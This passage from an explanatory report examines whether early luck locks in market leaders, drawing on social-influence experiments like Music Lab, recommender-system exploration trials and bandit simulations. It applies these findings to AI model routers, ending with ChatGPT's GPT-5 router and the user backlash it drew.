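A head start makes exploration more attractive. When one firm had the market to itself for 200 rounds, Thompson sampling was its best choice, because it could learn without losing users to a rival. In the setting with many very good and very bad options, a greedy newcomer won only 12% of users, compared with 30% when the established firm was also greedy. The newcomer won 15% when the established firm kept only the data from its head start, and 34% when it kept only its reputation, so most of the protection came from the data. Exploration that helps an established service find its best model can therefore also help it keep out new services.

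These simulations probably exaggerate how quickly users leave. With a satisfaction rate of 70%, an average of 100 ratings typically differs from the true rate by four or five points by chance, yet the simulated users all switch firms over the smallest difference. Aridor and colleagues also tried a version where 10% of users picked a firm at random. In the setting where Thompson sampling had done worst, its share rose from 43% after 2,000 users to 66% after 5,000 and 76% after 10,000, whereas it stayed at about 30% without the random users.

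Tests before launch can serve the same purpose as the practice rounds, and an AI service can run thousands of them without risking its reputation. Once the service has ranked its models, users should find modest exploration hard to notice. In the earlier example with two models, assigning 5% of requests at random lowers overall satisfaction by only a quarter of a percentage point. The competitive risk is greater for a new service that can't test its models thoroughly before launch and has to learn from its first users which ones are bad.

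## Do people follow earlier choices? Experiments on social influence

In the urn models, whether an early lead lasts depends on how strongly people respond to popularity, which can't be derived mathematically. Sociologists have measured it by letting people choose among songs, comments, fundraising projects and quiz answers while controlling what they see of earlier choices. None of these experiments involved AI models, but they directly test whether early luck leads to lasting success when people can see what others chose.

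### The Music Lab experiment

From October 2004 to March 2005, visitors to a website called Music Lab could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) covers the choices of 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site popular with American teenagers. An ordinary market happens only once, so nobody can tell how much of a song's success was luck. The researchers therefore ran the same market several times in parallel.

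The website assigned a fifth of its visitors at random to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others among eight "worlds". People in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, but not the counts from other worlds. All counts started at zero. The researchers used a song's popularity in the independent group as the measure of its quality.

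They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world both times. Experiment 1 showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the worlds of experiment 2, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, so popular songs had better positions as well as higher download counts.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. If mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads in a world and S is the number of songs,

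G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S).

G is zero when all songs are equally popular and close to one when a single song gets nearly every download. Unpredictability is the difference in a song's market share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all songs. With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%.

The paper shows the results as charts. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the values.

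| | Gini, no counts shown | Gini, counts shown | Unpredictability, no counts shown | Unpredictability, counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (random order) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Experiment 2 (ranked by downloads) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.27 points |

In experiment 2, a song's share of downloads typically differed between two worlds by more than half of its average share. Roughly a third of that difference would have arisen without imitation, because a song averaged about 21 downloads per world and small counts vary by chance. Ranking the songs seems to have mattered more than showing the download counts, but the layout and the visitors also changed between experiments. Visitors were 36% female in experiment 1 and 74% female in experiment 2.

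Quality still mattered a lot. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Middling songs varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in market share, since a song that many people like can be a modest success in one world and a huge hit in another. If AI models behaved like these songs, luck would seldom make a bad model the favourite but could easily decide between two decent ones.

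### Did quality catch up?

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the popularity ranking in each half with the quality ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The average correlation across the eight worlds rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in experiment 1 and from 0.57 to 0.66 in experiment 2. In the later half, samples of the same size from the independent group, whose members chose for themselves, had correlations of 0.79 in experiment 1 and 0.75 in experiment 2. The worlds' later correlation was therefore almost as high as the independent group's in experiment 1 but still clearly lower in experiment 2.

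Van de Rijt's explanation is that early visitors had no guidance on which of the 48 songs to try, and many missed the best ones. Later visitors mostly tried songs that others had downloaded. These tended to be good, so following others' choices helped people despite the early visitors' poor start.

The correlation between popularity and quality fell in only one of the 16 worlds, from 0.52 to 0.46. The same song was the most popular in every other world of experiment 2, but in this one a song that did poorly elsewhere stayed ahead of it in both halves. Van de Rijt acknowledges that this conflicts with self-correction, but one world is not enough to tell whether it was more than noise.

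Salganik and colleagues found that inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable over time and doubted that more visitors would have changed them much. This is compatible with van de Rijt's result, because Salganik and colleagues compared market shares and van de Rijt compared rankings. The same song can rank first in two worlds but have twice the market share in one of them.

### Turning the ranking upside down

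In the original experiment, false starts were accidental and mostly small. In 2008, Salganik and Watts deliberately created very large ones in a second study with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they inverted the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on. New visitors then saw these false counts, and their downloads were added to them.

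Salganik and Watts concluded that the false popularity became real over time for most songs, but that the very best songs recovered. People in the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs in total, presumably because they were less likely to want the songs at the top of the list.

Van de Rijt read the same data more optimistically. The inversion put a worse song ahead of a better one in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs. In all 20, the worse song's advantage shrank in both worlds, and in most of them people downloaded the better song more often after the inversion, although it now looked less popular. Even the song moved from first place to last caught up with the one that replaced it. Among the later half of visitors, it had 99 downloads to the other song's 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other.

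Van de Rijt describes both as a return to dominance, but 75 to 74 is practically a tie. The study also ended before the displayed counts had fully recovered, so the claim that every better song would eventually have overtaken its rival is an extrapolation. Still, these songs started with the largest disadvantage the researchers could give them, much larger than an unlucky first week would cause.

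### Trying a song and liking it

To download a song, visitors first had to decide to listen to it. Krumme and colleagues separated the two decisions and concluded that other people's choices affected only which songs visitors tried. In their model, the chance that the next listener tries song i is proportional to

Vᵢ × (w × Aᵢ + Dᵢ),

where Vᵢ depends on the song's position on the screen, Aᵢ is the appeal of its title, Dᵢ is its number of downloads so far, and w sets how much titles count compared with downloads. Appeal is the song's share of listens in the independent group. After listening, a person downloads the song with a fixed probability, which represents its quality and doesn't depend on its popularity.

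The best-fitting w was 900 for experiment 1 and 200 for experiment 2. Each world ended with about 1,000 downloads, so earlier downloads came to matter as much as the titles only near the end of experiment 1, but after about a fifth of the downloads in experiment 2. In experiment 2, each download also helped move a song up the list. With these values, the model produced Gini coefficients of 0.40 and 0.52, fairly close to the actual 0.35 and 0.51.

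The overall download rates fit this account. In experiment 2, people who could see download counts downloaded 40% of the songs they listened to, compared with 39% for people who couldn't. But the evidence that popularity didn't change what people thought of a song is indirect. Krumme and colleagues show that title appeal and quality are almost unrelated in the independent group, and that a model with fixed quality reproduces the overall statistics. Neither finding rules out that people liked a song slightly more because others had downloaded it.

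They also used the model to simulate a much longer version of experiment 2, with 100,000 listens instead of 2,500. Downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per hundred listens as people increasingly found songs they wanted. But the Gini coefficient reached 0.69, and a song's share still differed between worlds by an average of 0.83 percentage points. Without social influence, that difference nearly disappeared. In this model, imitation makes listeners better off on average, but luck still determines how much each good song benefits. Other researchers have since used the model to compare ranking rules.

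### One early vote on a comment

Popularity can also affect opinions more directly. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly altered the ratings of some of the 101,281 comments in the study. A comment with a fake positive vote was 32% more likely than an untreated one to get a positive vote from its next viewer. If 5% of viewers would normally vote a comment up, for example, the fake vote would raise that to 6.6%. These comments ended up with ratings about 25% higher on average.

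Fake negative votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further negative votes, but MIT News reports that positive votes outnumbered these. Aral thinks people are more sceptical of negative judgements and more inclined to correct them. Watts, of the Music Lab team, suggested that the asymmetry might simply reflect a general habit of voting positively on this site.

The effect appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. The researchers attribute it to both changed opinions and more people voting, so it is at least partly an exception to Krumme and colleagues' finding that popularity affects only what people try.

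Taylor's 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias describes the result as path dependence in ratings. This falls short of lock-in, because a 25% bonus would change the ranking only among comments of similar quality. One early vote wouldn't keep a comment that most readers dislike at the top of the page.

### Gifts of early success

In 2014, van de Rijt and three colleagues tested on four websites whether random success leads to more success. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) summarises the results. On the fundraising site Kickstarter, the researchers picked 200 projects that had received no money and donated to a random half of them. Other people then donated to 70% of the projects in that half, compared with 39% of the rest. The projects the researchers had chosen received an average of 2.49 later donations, and the rest received 1.11.

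On Epinions, where users rated each other's product reviews, reviews that the researchers rated "very helpful" averaged 14.9 further positive ratings after two weeks, compared with 11.4 for the others. Highly active Wikipedia editors who received an award from the researchers had more awards from fellow editors a month later. Adding signatures to petitions on Change.org had a weaker effect. *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) repeated the petition experiment with 400 petitions and found that early signatures attracted more signatures, but the effect was small.

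The recipients were chosen at random, so the gaps between them and the others were due entirely to luck, and those gaps didn't close during the study. Larger donations added little. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects without a donation from the researchers attracted money from others, compared with 74% of those given one donation and 87% of those given four. The difference between one donation and four could have been chance. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, says in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) that the initial boost is what matters, and that help has much more effect on people who start with very little.

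In the urn models, early luck has a lasting effect on equally good competitors only if the power α is at least 1. Kickstarter projects with four early donations later received 1.91 times as many as those with one, which would correspond to an α of about 0.47. Unlike competitors in the urn models, these projects don't compete for a fixed number of donors, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the feedback is weak enough for early luck to fade. Van de Rijt notes that the early donations didn't noticeably change how many projects reached their funding goals.

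### When a false lead shrinks

Van de Rijt's 2019 paper gives a test for whether a crowd can stay with the worse of two options. Suppose A is worse, meaning fewer than half of people would choose it if both were equally popular. A can keep its lead only if, at some majority share x, the next person chooses A with a probability of at least x. If 80% of earlier people chose A but only 65% of the next ones do, A still gains more choices than its rival, but its share falls. The next people then see a smaller majority, fewer of them choose A, and A's share keeps falling.

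People can imitate a great deal and still fail this test. Suppose 40% of people naturally prefer A, but by luck 90 of the first 100 choose it. If each later person's chance of choosing A is halfway between 40% and A's current share, the next person chooses A 65% of the time, and B takes the lead after about 2,500 choices. If people give their own preference only a tenth of the weight, B takes the lead only after almost a billion choices, so the correction can be too slow to matter, as with Friedman's urn.

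Real people seem to follow earlier choices much less than that. Van de Rijt applied the test to several earlier experiments, some of which appear in this table.

| Experiment | Earlier choices favouring the option | Next people choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching lines, everyone else gives the wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same, but one person gives the right answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which urn a ball came from, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
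| The same, small wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Rating two samples of the same wine | 100% | 66% |
| Kickstarter, four gifts against one | 80% | 66% |
| Epinions, four ratings against one | 80% | 48% |

In every row, people followed the majority too little for it to last. The urn guesses are especially informative because economic theory predicts that sensible people in that setting will ignore their own evidence and copy a clear majority, even when it is wrong. Participants were paid for correct answers, yet they still trusted their own evidence too much for a mistake to keep spreading.

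These experiments were too short to follow a lead until it disappeared, so van de Rijt ran a longer one on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants answered seven questions, each with two options, such as which of two artworks they preferred or which of two fictional candidates should be president. A control group answered without seeing any counts, and between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option, A. Another group of about 3,500 people saw running totals that started with 100 to 138 invented choices for A and 7 to 9 for B.

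The first 100 people to see these totals chose A about half the time, and the next 100 somewhat less often. On all seven questions, a majority of the people after that chose B, and B eventually overcame A's invented lead of about 93%. Over the whole run, between 34% and 43% of people chose A, barely more than in the control group.

Correction was easy here in one respect, because everyone saw both options and could judge them at a glance. Small differences between AI models, by contrast, show up only over many requests.

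### Why narrow leads can last

Most of the leads in the table were large, and a lead can shrink from 93% without disappearing. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, argue that the crucial point is where one option barely overtakes the other. Some people care only whether an option is ahead, not whether 51% or 95% chose it, so the chance that the next person chooses it jumps when it takes the lead.

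Let M be the size of that jump, and let d be the difference between the two options' chances when they are equally popular. The less appealing option, A, then has a chance of (1 − d)/2 at equal popularity. Just after it takes the lead, its chance is

(1 − d)/2 + M/2 = 1/2 + (M − d)/2.

When the worse option is ahead, its chance of being chosen is above one half whenever M is greater than d, so it can keep its lead. For example, suppose 45% of people choose A when neither option is ahead, so d is 10 percentage points. If the jump M is 16 points, A's chance is 37% when it is behind and 53% when it is ahead. If the size of the lead makes no further difference, A's share will settle near 53% if it pulls ahead early and near 37% if it falls behind. At 53%, the worse option keeps a small majority indefinitely, which is lock-in without monopoly.

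Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on three experiments. Van de Rijt's seven questions produced no lock-in. On several of them, people responded to which option was ahead but also had clear preferences. In a study of political opinions by Macy and colleagues, participants saw only whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to agree with a statement. On 19 of 20 statements, the party naturally less inclined to agree ended up more supportive in at least one of eight worlds. In a trivia experiment by Frey and van de Rijt, the less popular answer finished ahead at least once on 12 of 30 questions.

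Across the three experiments, the worse option finished ahead at least once in 27 of the 28 cases where M exceeded d, and in 5 of the 29 where it didn't. That is a strong fit, but the criterion is easy to meet by chance. Each trivia question was run in at least ten worlds of only 100 people. Without any imitation, an answer that 45% of people prefer has a 13% chance of winning a majority among 100 people, and about a 76% chance of doing so in at least one of ten such groups. Some of the apparent lock-in is therefore probably due to chance, and the paper acknowledges that longer trials might have reversed some of these results.

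The political experiment is less open to this objection because some of its jumps were as large as 70 points. It also shows how much the display matters. Participants who see exact numbers can see each dissenting choice weaken the majority, while those who see only who is ahead can't see any effect of dissent until the lead changes.

### What carries over to a hidden router

Users of an assistant with a hidden router see no download counts and often don't know which model is answering. They can't copy other users' choices of model, so the imitation found in these experiments should have little effect on their ratings.

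But social influence in these experiments also worked by changing what people tried, and a router controls that far more than a list of songs does. In Music Lab, anyone could scroll to the bottom of the page, which is how the best song came back after the inversion. Readers of the news site could rescue an unfairly downvoted comment because it was still on the page. Users of a greedy router can't rescue a neglected model, because they never see its answers. With a greedy router, undeserved criticism therefore lasts and undeserved praise doesn't, the opposite of what happened on the news site.

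Van de Rijt tested something closer to routing in an extra condition, which the paper describes in an appendix. People again saw counts with a 93% invented lead for A, but each place in the sequence was linked to two randomly chosen earlier ones. If those two had gone to different options, a participant chose between A and B. If both had gone to A, the software recorded another choice for A without asking anyone. If x is A's share so far and a is the chance that someone with a real choice picks A, the chance that the next recorded choice is A is

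x² + 2x(1 − x)a.

This is greater than x whenever a is above one half. At a 93% share, only about 13% of places involve a real choice, so A's lead hardly changes and people still see a large majority for it.

On two of the seven questions, this was enough to lock in the worse option. When they had a choice, 54% of participants chose the weaker presidential candidate and 55% chose the weaker environmental idea, compared with 40% and 31% in the control group. When the false start was the same but both options were always available, 43% and 36% chose the weaker option. Van de Rijt concludes that people stay with inferior options mainly because they have little chance to try the alternatives, and much less because they want to follow the crowd.

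The formula suggests that limited access is a serious obstacle even where counts don't sway people. If 40% of those with a real choice pick A, its lead shrinks, but its share would fall from 93% to half only after the total number of choices had grown about 400,000-fold. In the version where everyone saw both options, B became the majority choice after about 200 people.

A router that sends traffic to models in proportion to their past thumbs-ups would have much the same problem, since a model with more traffic can collect more thumbs-ups even if it satisfies a smaller share of users. A router that compares satisfaction rates avoids this mistake, though it still has to explore.

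### Public rankings of models

Leaderboards and lists of the most used models are closer to the original experiments, because people can see them before choosing. A usage ranking most closely resembles experiment 2 in Music Lab, because it puts popular options at the top and each new user who picks one strengthens its position. The results of that experiment suggest that luck could decide much of the order among good models, but a clearly bad one would probably not stay near the top for long.

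A leaderboard built from votes is less exposed to this if voters compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. A high rank may bring a model more users, but it can't sway the votes. The rank can still have an outsized effect on adoption. Two strong models are often hard to tell apart, which makes d small, and a ranked list draws attention to which model is ahead even when the difference in scores is no larger than chance would produce. Gelastopoulos and colleagues' condition for lock-in is easiest to meet in that situation.

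Music Lab's visitors could take part only once, but someone disappointed by the top-ranked AI model can try another the next day, and may do so many times in a year. But a company that has adapted its software to the leading model may not check the ranking again for months. The experiments on songs and comments can't settle which habit matters more. The publisher of a ranking could find out by showing randomly chosen groups of visitors closely matched models in different orders and recording which ones they were still using later.

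## Do recommender systems favour early leaders?

A recommender system chooses which few videos, songs or products from a huge catalogue to show each person, then learns from how people respond. This makes recommenders the closest large-scale precedent for a router that learns from its own choices. Unlike most routers, they have also been tested in live trials in which operators deliberately showed people neglected items.

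### How popularity bias arises

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more often than their popularity warrants. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) traces it to two sources. A small share of items gets most of the clicks, and recommenders trained on those clicks exaggerate that imbalance.

Suppose a platform shows two new cooking videos to 50 people each. In the long run, 30% of viewers would finish video A and 25% would finish video B. By chance, only 11 people finish A, while 15 finish B. The chance of 11 or fewer people finishing A was about 14%. When the platform retrains its recommender on these results, B ranks higher. Over the next month, the platform shows B 9,900 times and A 100 times, so B gains about 2,475 completed views and A gains about 30.

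The result of the second retraining depends on how the recommender measures popularity. If it counts completed views, B leads by 2,490 to 41 and looks about 60 times as popular, although a smaller share of its viewers like it. The platform will then show A even less. If the recommender divides completed views by showings, A leads by 27% to 25% and recovers, but only because the platform kept showing it occasionally. Without those 100 showings, A's record would still be 11 out of 50, however often the platform retrained.

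Many recommenders learn mainly from what people watched or bought. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that these data reflect both people's own preferences and the effects of earlier recommendations. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), the bias builds up with each cycle, making popular items increasingly dominant while little-known ones stay obscure.

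### When following popularity helps

Popularity is also evidence of quality, so a recommender that follows it might do better than people choosing on their own. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, work out when this happens in a simple model. Each of 1,000 items has a random quality between 0 and 1, and all start equally popular. With probability β, the next choice depends on popularity. Otherwise it depends on quality, and each item's chance is proportional to its quality. A popularity-based choice picks the item at rank r with probability proportional to

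r^(−α).

The power α sets how much attention goes to the top of the ranking. At α = 0, popularity-based choices are completely random. At α = 1, the top item gets about 13% of them, and at α = 3 it gets about 83%.

The chosen items have an average quality of two-thirds if nobody follows popularity, and one-half, no better than picking at random, if everybody does. For the cases in between, Ciampaglia and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 100 million choices each for every combination of α and β. When α was well below 1, following popularity lowered average quality, because those choices were spread over so many items that they mostly added noise. At α = 3 it also tended to lower quality, because items that got ahead by luck stayed at the top. Following popularity raised average quality only when α was around 1, and raised it most when β was about 0.3.

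Popularity can help in this model because people aren't very selective on their own. They pick an item of quality 0.9 only one and a half times as often as one of quality 0.6. If the popularity ranking were perfectly accurate, following it with α = 1 would give an average quality of about 0.87. But even in the best case, people ignore the ranking in about 70% of choices, and these independent choices, which a greedy router lacks, keep the ranking fairly accurate.

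*The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2015) compares ways of ranking songs in simulated markets with 50 songs and 20,000 listens. The simulations use Krumme and colleagues' model of Music Lab, in which people are more likely to listen to songs with prominent positions, appealing titles or many downloads. One policy ranks songs by downloads, as the original experiment did. Another estimates each song's quality as downloads divided by listens, starting with ten trial listens per song. It then picks the order that should produce the most downloads from the next visitor, given each song's estimated quality, title appeal and current popularity.

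Ranking by downloads turned some average songs into hits and sometimes left the best song with very few downloads. When titles were unrelated to quality, ranking by estimated quality and appeal consistently gave the best song the most downloads, roughly ten times as many as the others. This concentration made success more unequal than it was under ranking by downloads.

The better policy can still fail when a good song has an unattractive title. Suppose 80% of listeners would download song 1 and 50% would download song 2, but song 2's title is three times as appealing. Song 1 then needs a position almost twice as visible to get as many downloads. If the top position isn't that much more visible than the next, song 2 will come to dominate. In simulations where the best songs had the least appealing titles, one of the top four usually won, though not always the same one. A hidden router avoids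 this particular problem because users don't choose models by name.

### Retraining on a recommender's own choices

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with six kinds of recommender, adding ten new items at every step. In some simulations they trained the recommender once, and in others they retrained it at every step on all previous choices. To measure how similar users' choices became, they divided the number of items two users had both chosen by the number either had chosen. They compared the results with those for users who received ideal recommendations.

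After a single round of training, the choices of users with similar tastes became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the difference soon faded. With repeated retraining, the difference kept growing without a corresponding benefit to users. Users who benefited least from their choices also tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. A router that treats users as more alike than they are might similarly keep sending people with unusual needs to the majority's favourite model.

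A recommender that inferred hidden tastes from past choices concentrated attention on fewer items than one that matched users to descriptive tags, although both made users about equally alike. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted past choices differently to correct for the recommender's influence, which made users better off and their choices more varied.

These users and items were invented. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) starts from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm music plays, then simulates two years of choices with eight recommenders that retrain every month. It varies the share of choices that users make from the recommender's 20 suggestions.

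In the Amazon simulations, following recommendations usually made purchases more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when users ignored the suggestions to 0.95 when they always followed them. With the same recommender, for example, raising the share of choices that followed suggestions from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%. On Last.fm, overall concentration changed much less. A recommender that suggested items similar to a user's earlier choices even sent some extra attention to niche artists.

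Concentration grew more slowly as the simulated months passed, so the loop didn't continue until one item had everything. An early leader could still keep its lead after that lead stopped growing. The simulations also have no independent measure of quality, so it's unclear whether coffee's quality justified its gains.

### A nudge that changed a real recommender

Barlacchi and colleagues say evidence from real platforms is scarce because companies keep their data private, studies are short, and other researchers can rarely repeat them. One of the best recent measurements comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). The paper analyses an experiment from a campaign that went wrong, in which a large Chinese short-video platform tried in 2022 to get people to stop watching and go to bed.

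The platform recorded short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was time to sleep. For about a week, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users. The boost ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from a control group. About 18% of the users with the boost received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

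In the group with the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use rose by 2.18%. After the campaign, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender having shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. They call this an "inaction zone", where the system gets so little evidence about a category that it never changes its policy. Users' reactions to the reminders supplied that evidence. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the control group, and anime a 2.5% larger share. Both categories often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos.

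The researchers infer this change from the feeds and couldn't observe the recommender's internal estimates. Users may have changed too, since they also watched a larger share of the platform's recommendations in almost every category. More viewing at 3 a.m. is also a doubtful measure of satisfaction, particularly in a campaign for better sleep. Still, the changes in recommendations outlasted the boost by weeks, as one would expect if the recommender's estimate had stayed low until a small amount of outside traffic raised it.

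### Reserving space for new videos

Researchers at Google have tested deliberate exploration on platforms with billions of users. In *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023), Wang, Lu and colleagues reserve one place in the feed for videos that are new or have had little positive response. Software picks 50 candidates by comparing their content with what the user has watched before. Thompson sampling narrows these to ten, using early clicks that led to at least ten seconds of viewing, and the platform's main ranking model picks one. Once enough people have watched a video, it is no longer eligible for the reserved place and has to compete with everything else.

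To measure the effect, the researchers split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only a random 5% of the videos, with the reserved place switched on, while another 5% see only a different 5%, with it switched off. The proportions have to match because if 5% of users explored the entire catalogue, each video would get too little extra traffic to make a measurable difference.

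In a one-month trial, the reserved place increased the number of different videos that reached a given daily audience by 4% to 7.2%. Total viewing time fell by 0.12%, while viewing time for small creators rose by 5.5%. Creators also uploaded more, and this effect grew during the trial.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) follows videos for longer in a similar trial on a short-video platform. It counts only the positive interactions a video receives after it has graduated, so the extra exposure doesn't count as success. The table shows how many more videos reached each level in the group with reserved places.

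| Positive interactions after graduating | Time allowed | Increase in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 59% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

Even the number of the biggest hits rose by about half. If the ordinary recommender had been neglecting only weak videos, the increase should have shrunk towards zero at the higher levels. Some of the increase came from creators, who made more successful videos when new ones had a better chance. A theoretical paper, *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), describes the reverse effect, in which newcomers put in less effort when they expect too little early exposure for it to matter. A router that never tries new models could discourage developers in the same way.

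More hits don't necessarily mean happier users, since viewers have limited time and one video's success may come at another's expense. To test how having fewer videos available affects users, Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from each user in one group for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, which the platform estimates from a model of survey answers, fell, and the loss grew over time. The loss was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that found an audience. This shows that losing videos hurts users, but it is an extrapolation to say that finding more videos helps them to the same degree.

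A six-week trial gives more direct evidence. Su and colleagues replaced the ordinary ranking with a form of Thompson sampling for 0.3% of traffic. Positive interactions with recently published videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users increased steadily. This gentler exploration had a much smaller effect on which videos succeeded. In a separate trial that split both users and videos into groups, about 5% to 6% more videos reached 100 or 1,000 positive interactions within a week.

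*SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) reports a compatible result from Meta. Its method shows new videos first to people with social connections to the creator, then to users who resemble those who responded well. On a major video platform, this increased the distribution of new items by 36% without lowering the rate at which people engaged with them. Platforms can therefore test new items without showing them to people at random.

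### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

In an ordinary A/B test, the operator randomly assigns users to the current system or a new one and compares the results. Su and colleagues say that such tests of exploration often show no benefit, or even a loss. Only the test group gets the worse recommendations that come with exploration, but the recommender trains on everyone's data, so the control group also benefits from what is learned.

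Suppose exploration lowers each participating user's satisfaction by one point. If everyone took part, the extra data would improve recommendations enough to raise everyone's satisfaction by three points, for a net gain of two. Now suppose an A/B test assigns only half of the users to exploration. With half as much exploration, the better recommendations raise satisfaction by 1.5 points in both groups. The exploring group has a net gain of 0.5 points, while the control group gains the full 1.5. The test therefore makes exploration appear to lower satisfaction by one point, although introducing it for everyone would raise satisfaction by two.

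*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this distortion "symbiosis bias" and reports signs of it in a real experiment. A large recommender promoted recently published content in some countries but not in others. In countries without the promotion, users watched more of the new content when their country had more viewing in common with the countries where it was promoted. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not fully rigorous, but the result is what one would expect if discoveries spread through shared training data.

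An operator can stop the spread by training a separate recommender on each group's data. In the example above, the control group would then gain nothing, and exploration would correctly appear to help. But the measured benefit would be only 0.5 points, because each recommender learns from half of the users. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that complete separation is often infeasible.

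Su and colleagues separated the data in a trial with 5% of traffic. They trained one model on data from users who explored and another on data from users who didn't, then used both in the same system without exploration, so the models differed only in their training data. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploration data, and its advantage was still growing after three months, so a trial of a week or two would have missed most of it.

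*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes letting both test groups share data but weighting the data during training. As Brennan and colleagues describe the method, each algorithm gives less weight to data that it probably would not have collected itself. This requires knowing the probability that each algorithm would have made each recommendation, which can be hard to estimate for a large recommender. It should be easier for a router that picks among a few models with known probabilities.

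### How far the comparison with routers holds

A recommender has far more options to test than a router does. The platform that Luo and colleagues studied has over 400 million daily users, who each receive about 400 videos a day. Showing each of a billion videos 400 times would take all of its traffic for two and a half days, and many of those showings would go to people outside the video's natural audience. A router with five models can collect 400 ratings of each from 40,000 requests, if it divides the requests evenly and 5% of users leave a rating. Because recommenders have to leave most items barely tested and a router with reasonable traffic doesn't, evidence from recommenders probably exaggerates how hard it is to give a neglected model a fair trial.

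On the other hand, a mistake about a single option can do more harm in a router than in a recommender system. A platform that overlooks a good cooking video can usually offer its users another, but if a router overlooks the best of five models, the mistake can affect every user on every request until someone corrects it.

Google's gains also don't translate directly to routers. A video platform benefits from having thousands of successful videos because few people want to watch the same one twice, but an assistant's users may be happy with the same model every day. Exploration helps them only if it finds a model that is better overall or better at some kinds of request.

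Routers also get less feedback from each attempt. A viewer reacts to almost every video by watching or skipping it, but most people who get an answer from an AI assistant do not rate it. The operator of a small service may therefore find it hard to give two groups of users separate routers with separate records, since each router would learn from only half of the ratings. The operator also cannot divide five models between the groups, as Google divided its videos, because neither router could then choose from all five.

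## Have early leaders kept their place among AI models?

ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and in June 2026 it was still the main AI assistant for 58% of American adults who used one. Its models have been replaced much more often. The default for free users was GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025, GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. A service can therefore keep an early lead for years even if none of its models leads for more than a few months.

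Most of the evidence since 2025 concerns people who chose a model or service themselves. The only two prominent cases of a router that learned from users' reactions are the one OpenAI launched with GPT-5 and Arena's Max.

### The rise and retreat of the GPT-5 router

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's long menu of models with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI said the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data about when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and how often answers were correct.

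This design gave the reasoning model some protection against a bad start. Requests for careful thought went to it regardless of its record, and OpenAI could check correctness without relying on users' opinions.

After the launch, many users resented losing control over which model they got, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, and some missed older models they had treated as friends or therapists. OpenAI quickly brought back one of these, GPT-4o, for paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing. Within days it had also restored the model menu, according to Samaa TV, with the router as an "Auto" option next to "Fast" and "Thinking".

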